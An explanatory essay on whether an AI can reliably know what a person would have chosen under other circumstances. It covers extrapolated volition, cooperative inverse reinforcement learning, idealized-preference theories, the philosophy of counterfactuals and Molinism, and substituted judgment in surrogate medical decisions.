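# Can an AI reliably know what a person would have chosen under other circumstances?

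## What does it mean to say what a person would have chosen, and which AI proposals depend on it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. But what people ask for, what they choose and what they would choose with better information often differ. Under several proposals, an AI would act on what a person would choose if they knew more, thought longer or faced a situation they have never been in. Nobody can observe such a choice. Whether an AI could still know it is partly a philosophical question about whether there is any fact to know. It is also partly a question of measurement, since people and machines both predict choices and researchers can score some of those predictions.

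*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on what a very powerful AI should do, illustrates most of the problem with a small example. Fred has to choose between box A and box B, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and guesses that it is in A, so he asks for A, but the diamond is in B. Someone who knows this and gives him A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. Fred was disappointed with A and would have been happier with B. He would predictably look back and wish he had taken B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because of a guess. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

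All four statements are true of Fred, but some can be true without the others. If he gives box A away unopened, he never learns of his mistake and never regrets it, but the fourth statement is still true. That statement is a counterfactual preference claim, which says that a person would have chosen or preferred something if a condition that does not hold had held. The "if" part is the antecedent. Fred's antecedent is that he knew where the diamond was. It leaves out whether he peeked or heard it from a friend or a known liar, but that omission seems harmless in this case.

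A choice is an act that other people can observe, while a preference is a ranking in somebody's mind that they have to infer. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B. Economists have long tried to close the gap by inferring preferences from choices, a method they call revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of machine learning adopted this method. It fails in ordinary situations. A polite guest may want the last slice of cake and still leave it on the plate. An AI that predicts she will leave it is right about her choice, but if it concludes that she didn't want the cake, it is wrong about her preference. A counterfactual claim can concern either one, and a good deal of confusion comes from testing predictions about choices and reporting the results as findings about preferences.

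A forecast can be tested directly, unlike a claim about what someone would have chosen. "If someone tells Fred tonight, he will choose B tomorrow" is a forecast, and we can test it by telling Fred and seeing what he chooses. We can't do the same for "If someone had told Fred yesterday, he would have chosen B", because yesterday is over and nobody told him. The same evidence may support both sentences, but successful forecasts support the counterfactual only to the extent that Fred yesterday and Fred tomorrow are alike in the ways that matter to the choice.

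### Four degrees of change

Some predictions of what a person would choose go much further beyond what is on record than others. Suppose Ruth ordered a cappuccino at her usual café on Monday.

1. The same question asked again. Will she order a cappuccino from the same menu next Monday?
2. A new question. The café adds desserts, which she has never ordered there. Which one will she pick?
3. A changed condition. What would she have ordered on Monday if the cappuccino had cost twice as much?
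4. A changed chooser. What would she order if she had read all the research on caffeine and sleep and thought it through, or if she had grown up in a house where everyone drank tea?

We can usually learn the answer to the first two by waiting. The third is a counterfactual about Monday, but the café can double its price next week, or double it for half of its customers, and see what people do. The fourth involves a "changed chooser", an imagined version of the person who is better informed, more rational or shaped by a different life. Neither waiting nor a price experiment can produce that version of her.

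The borders between these categories are not sharp. Fred-who-knows is strictly a changed chooser, since he has a belief that the real Fred lacks, but a friend could give the real Fred that belief in one sentence. Yudkowsky remarks that the two Freds are so close that people skip the extrapolation and simply say "Fred wants box B". He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling to answer. By then he would have dropped many of the beliefs he grew up with, today's Fred might not recognise him, and his answer might well depend on how those years went.

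### Where the claims enter AI proposals

How much an AI proposal depends on counterfactuals is determined by what the AI is meant to follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the list of options that most later writers use: an AI could follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI in both directions, describes following informed preferences as doing what I would want "if I were rational and informed". This is a claim about what a person would prefer under a very large hypothetical change.

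Revealed preferences, the ones people show through their behaviour, are easy to collect, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to fit what they could get. Someone may click on a link without gaining anything from it or caring about it. Designers therefore have a reason to use informed preferences, which avoid some of these problems but are harder to infer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and adds a dynamic problem, that the target may move. Behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want now, and weaker evidence of what they would want after an education they never received.

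### Extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is what a person, or humanity, would want after specified improvements in knowledge, reasoning and reflection. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humankind's extrapolated volition, so far as it is coherent. He summarized this as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", with the AI acting where the results converge. Each phrase sets a separate condition, and the conditions differ greatly in what a predictor would need to work out.

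The example of Fred and the diamond illustrates *knew more*. We change only Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond and see which box he picks. Yudkowsky allows that even here the answer can be unclear. If Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to say what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant at an empty box, then he has what Yudkowsky calls a muddled volition.

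In Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster", the person has more time to reason about the same facts. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, given another week, find a neat solution with three ropes and a teddy bear, and like it better. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking smarter, so the hypothetical can require a different brain as well as more time.

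The condition *were more the people we wished we were* changes a person's motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can look into Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he doesn't believe hatred justifies killing, and that he hopes to be free of hatred one day. When the hatred is reduced in the AI's model of Fred, the resulting Fred is horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. That conclusion depends on a prediction about how Fred's other convictions would settle without his hatred, which can't be checked against a simple fact such as the contents of a box.

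The phrase *had grown up farther together* means the AI would have to model conversations and whole cultures as well as individual minds, because people change their minds when they interact with others. Yudkowsky grants that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, and adds that individual volition is no easier.

Yudkowsky was open about uncertainty, and three of his measures are useful for any claim about what a person would have chosen. *Spread* covers cases where the extrapolation gives no single answer, as when you might predictably have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would first need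 long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls the measures ad hoc, but distance is a way to grade the fourth degree of change, which runs from Fred with one more fact to a being that Fred could not understand.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, reduces the ways of improving one person to three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you judge that the friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. People make such extrapolations all day and mostly get them right. The full proposal extends this to imagined people who know everything the AI knows and have considered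 all the arguments, and Arbital warns against giving this task to the first advanced AI. The entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, concedes that nobody can run the full process, so its result remains uncertain. An approximation by a good enough AI, working from a good model of the person's mind, would still count as evidence.

Extrapolated volition therefore needs the fourth degree of change, in its most demanding form. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a milder version, in which users can authorise an AI system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. An assistant that keeps someone off a gambling site tonight because they would want that when calmer is extrapolating only a short way, and the user can confirm or reject its judgement in the morning.

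### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it does not know and must infer from what the human does. It takes those preferences as they are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from someone's behaviour the reward, or score for outcomes, that they seem to be pursuing.

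A CIRL game has a set of world states and two players, a human and a robot, each with a set of possible actions. A transition rule gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and actions, and it depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human cares about. A prior distribution covers the first state and θ, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At the start, θ is set at random. Only the human sees it, though both players know the prior. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which is the human's.

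The robot keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After each human action it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(the human's action | state, θ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

The last factor in the rule already contains counterfactual claims, one for each value of θ. To learn anything from watching somebody make two staples, the robot needs a number for how likely that person would have been to make them if she had cared only for paperclips. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) draws attention to the same dependence: what the robot learns from an action turns on the human's whole policy, including everything she would have done with other goals. Designers usually fill the gap with a standard assumption, which Zhi-Xuan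 and colleagues write as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The chance of a choice c rises exponentially with its expected utility, and β measures how consistently the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes to pick the best option almost every time. Once the robot has estimated the utilities from observed choices, it can use the formula to calculate a probability for every option on any menu, including menus the person has never seen.

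An example in the 2016 paper illustrates the step with numbers. A woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below one third, one of each when it is in the middle third, and two paperclips when it is above that. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. After seeing her make two staples, it treats all values between 0 and one third as equally likely, acts on their average, one sixth, and makes 90 staples. She would have picked the same option for any θ below one third, although she never faced that choice because she can make only two items.

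The robot can do worse when θ is in the middle third. If a woman's θ is 0.35, the same rule has her make one of each, so the robot's average estimate of θ becomes one half. It then makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. The robot's implicit claim about what she would have chosen is false, and the 8.5 she loses is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call regret, the reward missed through not knowing the true θ. The robot's arithmetic was correct, but her choice from the small menu could not show the difference in preference that determined the best choice from the large one.

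People who know that a robot is watching can choose in a way that helps it, and their choices can then differ from their preferences again. With θ at 0.49, a woman slightly prefers two staples, worth 1.02, to one of each, worth 1. In the best joint solution she still makes one of each, because the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. If she made two staples, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. An observer who assumed that she chose what she preferred would wrongly conclude that she prefers one of each to two staples.

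Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot took over from a random square and had to act well even in places the demonstration might not have visited. Across 500 randomly drawn values of θ, the robot had less regret after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations designed to collect the most reward. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the human was moderately rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect rationality, too many values of θ fitted the same path. The experimenters could calculate regret because they had set θ themselves. No such record exists of a real person's preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that different accounts of those preferences can fit the same behaviour equally well.

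An assistance game mainly needs the second degree of change, the new question, and it runs into the third whenever the robot acts in conditions unlike those in which it observed the human. The fourth never arises because the model assumes that θ is static. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) bases its faster method on the human being a "full information agent", meaning that she knows her own reward function. The term does not imply that she knows where the diamond is or that she would stand by her wants after reflection.

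Later work relaxes parts of this. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, evolving preferences people bring to a language-model assistant, and extends the model to goals that nobody listed in advance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, where the human can see the state of the world and the assistant sees only what the human does. They give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable, even when the human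 knows exactly what she wants.

### Idealized preferences

Philosophers were theorizing about what idealized versions of people would choose long before anyone proposed building the idea into a machine. On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, motivates this view with a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know the marriage would make her miserable, and with someone who has no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it. Sobel counts Sidgwick, Rawls, Harsanyi, Hare, Brandt and Railton among those who have endorsed or developed such accounts.

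Peter Railton gives the most careful formula in *Moral Realism* (1986). It involves a person, A, and A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defect in his reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's actual condition. The wording is roundabout because asking what A+ wants for himself would give the wrong answer. For instance, A+ has no use for more information, while A may need it badly.

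Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, an all-knowing version of him, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, which would settle his stomach and even ease his homesickness. Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the claim about his interest true, and the wishes of Lonnie-Plus follow from those facts. An AI that recognised dehydration could therefore recommend water without simulating Lonnie-Plus. This shortcut works when the goal is clear and only the means are in doubt. When someone is deciding whether to have children, it is much less clear which facts would determine what is in their interest.

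Richard Brandt's 1979 book, quoted in Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, defines a desire as rational if it would survive, or be produced by, careful "cognitive psychotherapy". By this Brandt meant confronting the desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment, without using praise, reward, prestige or value-laden language to influence the result. Someone could try a rough version of this procedure on a real person, whereas nobody could give a person the complete knowledge that Railton's account requires. A drawback, which Sennett presses using the example of an alcoholic, is that Brandt's definition counts a craving as rational if it persists after the person has confronted all the relevant facts.

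These theories need the fourth degree of change, and AI researchers have borrowed from them directly. Gabriel's "informed preferences" are an idea of the same kind, and the LessWrong entry lists Railton among its closest academic antecedents. Some philosophers and economists still support such theories. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed kind. Whether anyone could find out what an A+ would want is a separate question, and Sobel records the suspicion that it would be impossible to know much about this.

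One practical way to find out what a person would have chosen is to ask them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper against aligning AI with aggregated human preferences, discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They call this a genuine improvement on ordinary feedback, but only a partial one, because people's prior opinions can shape their answers. The person is also predicting what a slightly different version of themselves would prefer, and that prediction may be wrong.

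### What "reliably know" requires

One right answer about Fred would not show that an AI knows what people would have chosen, since a coin flip would also be right half the time. Railton mentions in passing reliabilist theories of knowledge, which hold that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on the process that produced it. This report uses "reliably know" in that sense, so the AI's process has to get such claims right across many cases. Judging whether it does involves three things.

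A program that predicts people's choices must beat a sensible baseline. If 80 of every 100 customers in Ruth's café order coffee, a program that answers "coffee" for everybody is right 80 per cent of the time without using any information about Ruth. A program that is right 82 per cent of the time has learned a little. Headlines tend to give only the percentage, which doesn't show how much a program improves on the baseline.

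The AI must also be calibrated, meaning that predictions it gives a 70 per cent chance come true 70 per cent of the time. When a person's volition has what Yudkowsky calls spread, so that it can't be predicted with certainty, the AI should give a probability. If it is certain that the person will want a banana tomorrow, its certainty is a mistake even if the prediction comes true. But a calibrated AI isn't necessarily accurate. If 80 per cent of customers order coffee, a program that gives every customer an 80 per cent chance of ordering it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one customer from another.

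The hardest requirement to meet is a record of successful predictions in the circumstances the claim is about. A program that has predicted Ruth's orders for a year at ordinary prices has a record only for ordinary prices. Its prediction of what she would do at double the price may be right, but testing that would take something like a week at double the price. An AI in an assistance game can build a record on new questions fairly directly, by predicting each choice before the person makes it. Claims about changed conditions need experiments, or evidence from other people who were really in those conditions. When the claim is about a changed chooser, short extrapolations can sometimes be tested, for example by telling Fred about the diamond and seeing what he chooses. We can never observe the choices of a Ruth who grew up in another family, or of an A+ who knows everything, so confidence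 in those predictions has to rest on something other than a record of success.

How accurate an extrapolation must be depends on its use. Yudkowsky wanted a far higher standard for extrapolations used to recommend something than for those used to warn against something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

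## Is there a fact about what a person would have chosen?

An AI can be accurate about what a person would have chosen only if that question has an answer. Suppose someone asks whether Ruth would have ordered tea on Monday if her cappuccino had cost twice as much. If she is close to undecided at that price, perhaps nothing about her or her surroundings determines what she would have done. Asking what Ruth would order if she were thinking clearly raises a different problem, because the answer may depend on how clearly she is thinking and on her mood, and the question leaves both open.

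### Nearest possible worlds

Philosophers usually explain counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. To find out whether Ruth would have ordered tea at the higher price, we consider worlds in which the price was higher but which otherwise resemble ours as much as possible, and see what she orders there. Robert Stalnaker proposed an account of this kind in 1968, and David Lewis proposed another in 1973. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, boils them down to a line each. If A is the antecedent and C is what supposedly follows, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true

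- for Stalnaker, when C is true in *the* A-world most similar to ours;
- for Lewis, when C is true in *all* the A-worlds most similar to ours.

Lewis's official wording is more complicated, because he thought there might be no most similar world. For example, a world where the cappuccino cost a penny more is more similar to ours than one where it cost two pence more, a world where it cost half a penny more is more similar still, and so on without end. The simpler version is enough here.

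The two accounts differ when several worlds are equally close to ours. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. A world where both composers were French seems no closer to ours than one where both were Italian. On Lewis's account, it is therefore false that if they had been compatriots, they would both have been French. It is also false that they would both have been Italian, since neither holds in all the nearest worlds. Stalnaker's account requires a single nearest world, and it is hard to see what could determine which world that is.

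This disagreement concerns a principle called conditional excluded middle:

(if A, it would be that C) or (if A, it would be that not-C)

Stalnaker accepts the principle that either Ruth would have ordered tea or she wouldn't have. In any single world she either orders tea or doesn't, so one half of the principle has to be true. Lewis rejects it, because she might order tea in some of the nearest worlds and not in others. Stalnaker later dealt with such ties by letting us choose arbitrarily among the tied worlds. A counterfactual is true if it is true whichever world we choose, false if it is false whichever we choose, and otherwise indeterminate. If Ruth orders tea in only some of the tied worlds, the principle is still true, but each half of it is indeterminate.

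Suppose that at the double price Ruth is close to undecided. In some of the nearest worlds she notices the cake that goes well with tea, and in others somebody is blocking her view of it. Lewis would call "she would have ordered tea" false, and Stalnaker would call it indeterminate. Neither would call it true, so an AI that names any one drink has not given a true answer.

The choice between the two accounts still affects what an AI may infer. Suppose a hospital's AI has good grounds for rejecting the claim that a patient would have agreed to an operation. If conditional excluded middle holds, it can conclude that she would have declined. If Lewis is right, that conclusion doesn't follow, because she may have been undecided rather than opposed.

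### Counterfactuals of freedom

Theologians debated such claims centuries before anyone analysed them using possible worlds. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, held that God knows what every person would freely do in every possible situation. He called this middle knowledge, because it lies between God's knowledge of what must be true and God's knowledge of what he has decided to bring about. Philosophers now call claims about what a person would freely do counterfactuals of freedom. Koons (2022), in *Some Puzzles about Molinist Conditionals*, describes them as contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, yet knowable to God before he decides which world to make. Since Molina's God has all the evidence and makes no mistakes, he could fail to know what a person would freely do only if there were no fact to know.

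In 1977, the philosopher Robert Adams argued that there is no fact about what a person would freely have chosen, an argument known as the grounding objection. He used a biblical story in which David, hiding in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come after him. God says that Saul will, so David leaves, and Saul never comes. Adams could find nothing that would make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. Logic doesn't require it. If prior causes had required it, the siege would not have been a free act in Adams's sense. Saul's intentions and character don't settle it either, since a free person can change his mind or act out of character. Adams thought they support only the weaker claim that Saul would *probably* have besieged the town.

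Alvin Plantinga replied in 1985 that he was more confident that some counterfactuals of freedom could be true than that every truth needs something to ground it. He also asked what grounds the truth that someone freely did something yesterday. If the answer is just that the person did it, a defender of Molina can likewise say that Saul was just such that he would have besieged Keilah.

Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't help anyone find out what Saul would have done. An act from yesterday had witnesses and left traces, but the supposed fact about what Saul was "such that" he would do leaves no traces beyond his intentions and character, which Adams had already taken into account.

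Much of the later debate is about whether Molina's view is compatible with freedom. Adams (1991) builds on William Hasker's argument that people do not bring about the truth of the counterfactuals about them, and so would have no power to act differently. *Truth and Molinism* objects that Hasker gives no support for a crucial step of this argument. Climenhaga and Rubio, in *Molinism*, also conclude that people would not be free if Molina were right.

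Stefánsson (2017) offers a secular version of the idea that there are ungrounded truths about what would have happened. He suggests that counterfactuals are made true by primitive facts that nobody can observe, which he calls counterfacts. Hájek (2020), in *Contra counterfactism*, traces the idea back to the Molinists and rejects it, mainly because it requires an extravagant number of extra facts. For example, there would have to be a fact now about exactly how many heads would come up if a coin were tossed 1,000 times.

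Counterfacts would be useless to a predictor in any case. They are supposed to be independent of all the ordinary facts, so two people could be alike in every memory, habit and neuron and still differ in what they would have chosen. An AI with complete records of both would have to make the same prediction for both, and so be wrong about one of them.

### If choices are partly a matter of chance

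*Most Counterfactuals are False*, by Hájek, raises the most sweeping doubt. It borrows a story from Stalnaker in which Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin and a thief runs off with it before they can look. One insists it landed heads, the other tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it *would* have landed. Stalnaker thinks there is little temptation to say that one of them must be right. Hájek goes further and says both are wrong, because if the toss is a matter of chance, nothing determines how it would have landed.

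He thinks the same is true of a heavily biased coin. If there is any chance of tails, however small, it is false that the coin would have landed heads. A 2007 blog post that shares his title, *Most Counterfactuals are False*, gives a shorter version of the argument. If there is some chance that the coin would land tails, then it might not land heads, and if it might not land heads, it is false that it would.

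Treating a very high chance as good enough, as many people will want to, leads to a contradiction. Hájek's argument for this works for choices as well as coins. Suppose that at the double price Ruth has a 99 per cent chance of ordering her cappuccino anyway, and that we treat this as enough to say that she would. Now imagine 500 such mornings, each with the same independent chance. By our rule, she would order cappuccino each morning, and so on all 500. But the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance that she orders something else at least once is above 99 per cent, so by the same rule she would not order cappuccino on all 500 mornings. Raising the threshold above 99 per cent doesn't help, because a longer run of mornings brings the contradiction back.

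One could avoid this problem by denying that separate "would" claims add up to a joint one, but that inference is valid in both Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics. The arithmetic also matters in practice, because an AI that extrapolates how a person would change over years of imagined experience has to combine a great many predictions. Even if it is justified in being 99 per cent sure of each one, at least one is almost certain to be wrong.

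Quantum mechanics appears to make nearly everything partly a matter of chance. Hájek points out that a person who jumps has a tiny chance of not coming down. He concludes that most counterfactuals people utter are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down", although he thinks they are often close enough to the truth to be worth asserting.

What survives is the kind of claim that Adams allowed about Saul. In Hájek's theory, a plain "would" claim is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly before A could have come about. He calls this the fork time. But he also defines a graded version:

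"if A, it is p probable that C" is true when ch(C | A) = p at the fork time

Here ch is the objective chance. If Ruth's chance of ordering tea was 60 per cent, "she would have ordered tea" is false and "it is 60 per cent probable that she would have ordered tea" is true. Other philosophers count a "would" claim as true when the chance is merely very high. They must then account for the 500 mornings, but they can agree with Hájek about the graded claims.

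Graded claims are enough for most of the AI proposals. Yudkowsky's "spread" was meant to capture them, and Fred's chance of choosing box B once he knows where the diamond is must be very close to 1. But graded claims do limit what a predictor can achieve. If each person in a large group has a 60 per cent chance of choosing tea, and there is nothing more to know about them, then even a faultless AI that has to name one drink per person can't expect to be right more than 60 per cent of the time.

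### If the world is deterministic

If the world is deterministic, so that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, a different problem arises. The state of the universe long ago would then have fixed the café's prices, so a higher price on Monday was impossible given everything that had happened before. *Special-science counterfactuals* (List, 2022) describes three options. We can imagine that a small miracle broke the laws of nature on Monday morning, or that the past was different all the way back to the Big Bang. Or we can say that there is no possible world in which the price was higher, in which case every claim about what would have happened at that price is trivially true, however absurd.

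List avoids all three by asking at what level of description the claim is made. Psychology describes people in terms of beliefs, desires and choices, and many different arrangements of particles can amount to the same psychological state. Even if each arrangement has only one possible future, two that amount to the same psychological state can have different futures, so the same psychological past can lead to more than one outcome. To evaluate a claim about Ruth, we go back to a point at which, described in terms of people and prices, the café could have charged more. We keep the psychological past and laws as they were and see what she does in the nearest histories that branch off from there, without having to imagine a miracle or a different Big Bang.

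This grounds counterfactuals about people in their psychology, but it doesn't restore the definite answers that Hájek argued against. List holds that human choices are open at the psychological level, and that different options really are available to the person choosing. If so, Ruth may order tea in some of the branching histories and coffee in others. Her psychology again supports only a claim about what she would probably do.

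A critic could say that this openness is only ignorance, and that a detailed enough brain scan would show exactly what Ruth was going to do. List replies that we should accept that choices are open because our best theories of human behaviour treat them that way. Another reply doesn't depend on his view of levels. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington's remark that ordinary antecedents are "not normally specific enough to be fed into deterministic laws". To calculate how a coin would have landed, we would need to know exactly how the person would have tossed it, and "if you had tossed it" doesn't specify that. Similarly, a perfect scan of Ruth's brain might narrow the odds considerably, but "if the price had been double" doesn't specify who would have told her, in what tone, or how long the queue behind her would have been.

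### When the "if" leaves too much open

With Ruth and the queue, the missing details only add some noise, but in other cases they decide the answer. Hájek asks people about the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Nearly everyone tells him it is false because Baghdad isn't in Italy, even though he and his listeners are much more likely to go to Rome. When an "if" clause covers several quite different situations, people expect the claim to hold in each of them.

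Medicine has long dealt with antecedents like this. When patients can't decide for themselves and have left no instructions, doctors and courts often rely on substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if competent. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) traces the idea to a nineteenth-century legal fiction. When relatives of a person the law called a lunatic wanted a share of his spare income, judges who thought this reasonable needed a way to allow it, so they asked whether he would have given the money away if he had been of sound mind. Even then, courts alternated between asking what this particular man would have done and what any reasonable person would have done in his place.

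The usual worry about substituted judgment is that surrogates, the people who decide for the patient, may guess wrong. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) raise a deeper problem in *What the patient would have decided*. They argue that the standard is "indeterminate in content" because it doesn't specify how competent we should imagine the patient to be, or what else we should imagine about the patient's outlook and circumstances.

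An example from *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* shows how much can depend on this. Phil is a retired philosopher whose life revolved around rational inquiry and his family. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks, and even small decisions frightened him. After a severe stroke he is permanently unconscious, a respirator is keeping him alive, and his eldest daughter has to decide whether to turn it off. What would Phil decide if he were competent? The same paper goes through the conditions that Broström and colleagues consider:

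- *Most recent.* We could ask what Phil would have decided when he was last competent. But many patients lose their abilities slowly, so their last competent period may also be their worst. Phil at that stage would probably have found the decision too daunting and left the respirator on.
- *Most favourable.* We could go back to before the decline began, or to when his judgment was at its peak. Phil would then probably have refused the respirator, since nothing he cared about is left in his present life. But outside circumstances also influence what people decide at any given time, so different good years could give different answers, and nothing but an arbitrary choice picks out one of them.
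- *Most characteristic.* We could ask what would have been typical of him over his whole life. This goes wrong for someone whose typical state was a bad one for making decisions. Broström and colleagues describe a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life and would characteristically have been too indifferent to decide at all.
- *Mixed.* We could combine conditions that are recent enough, favourable enough and characteristic enough, even if they never occurred together. But the result is a patient who never existed, and the point of the standard was to respect the one who did.
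- *Ideal.* We could imagine the patient with perfect judgment in perfect circumstances. This patient never existed either, and is an idealized chooser of the kind that full-information accounts rely on.

The theory of nearest worlds doesn't solve this problem, because similarity alone doesn't give us a reason to care about one version of Phil more than another. The competent Phil most like the actual one is arguably the anxious man of last year, but hardly anyone would think that his panic attacks should therefore determine whether he lives.

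Broström suggests that the reason should come from whatever justifies the standard. The usual justification is that it protects the patient's autonomy. In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) find that the reasons for respecting real choices mostly don't carry over to imaginary ones. For instance, people often enjoy making their own decisions, and children learn to run their lives by making some, but an unconscious patient gets neither benefit from a decision he never made. Broström himself proposes that substituted judgment expresses respect for the patient's point of view. If so, the antecedent may not need to be spelled out in detail, and a wrong guess does no moral harm in itself. This may comfort Phil's daughter, but it doesn't help someone designing an AI that is supposed to do the right thing *because* its guess is correct.

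### Conscious enough to consent

A related puzzle is whether imagining a competent patient changes the condition that the decision is about. Nagasawa's *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* describes the case of Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who fell into a permanent coma during a hernia operation in 1979. He had said earlier that it is right to withdraw a respirator only if the patient is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. Edward Wierenga pointed out in 1983 that if Fox were able to consent, he would be conscious, and so by his own principle he would not agree to the withdrawal.

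Deborah Barnbaum answered in 1999 that this mixes up two worlds. She argued that we should imagine a Fox who can consent, and ask what he would want done in the actual world, where he is unconscious. This seems to solve the problem, though Johansson and Broström object in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* (2011) that it misses the moral point of substituted judgment.

Nagasawa accepts a version of the repair but describes a patient it can't help. John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions, and the trial judge agreed, reasoning that Storar would have wanted this too if he had been able to form a preference. But Storar had never made a reasoned decision. There might be one nearest world in which a competent Storar wants the transfusions stopped and another, just as near, in which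 he doesn't. An expert at the hearing compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The antecedent is far too open to settle the question, and nothing in Storar's history could ground an answer either. Nagasawa notes that babies and small children raise the same difficulty.

### Borrowing the patient's values

The paper that introduces Phil proposes a way to avoid this problem. Under its Mixed Judgment Standard, the surrogate asks "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" instead of what the patient would decide. Phil's daughter imagines caring about inquiry and family as he did, thinks it through in her own way, and has the respirator turned off. She needs to know only his values, not how he made decisions at any particular age. The paper argues that values are more stable than preferences and easier for other people to see, because they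 show up in what someone does over many years.

The standard has some merit, since much of what people know about each other is what they care about, and it would be strange to ignore that because nobody can say which year's Phil should decide. But it gets its definite answer by changing the question from what Phil would have chosen to what his daughter would decide if she had his values. The new question is underspecified too, since her answer may depend on how fully she takes on his outlook and how she copes with grief. The paper acknowledges that grief and stress could affect her decision, and replies that they would affect ordinary substituted judgment too.

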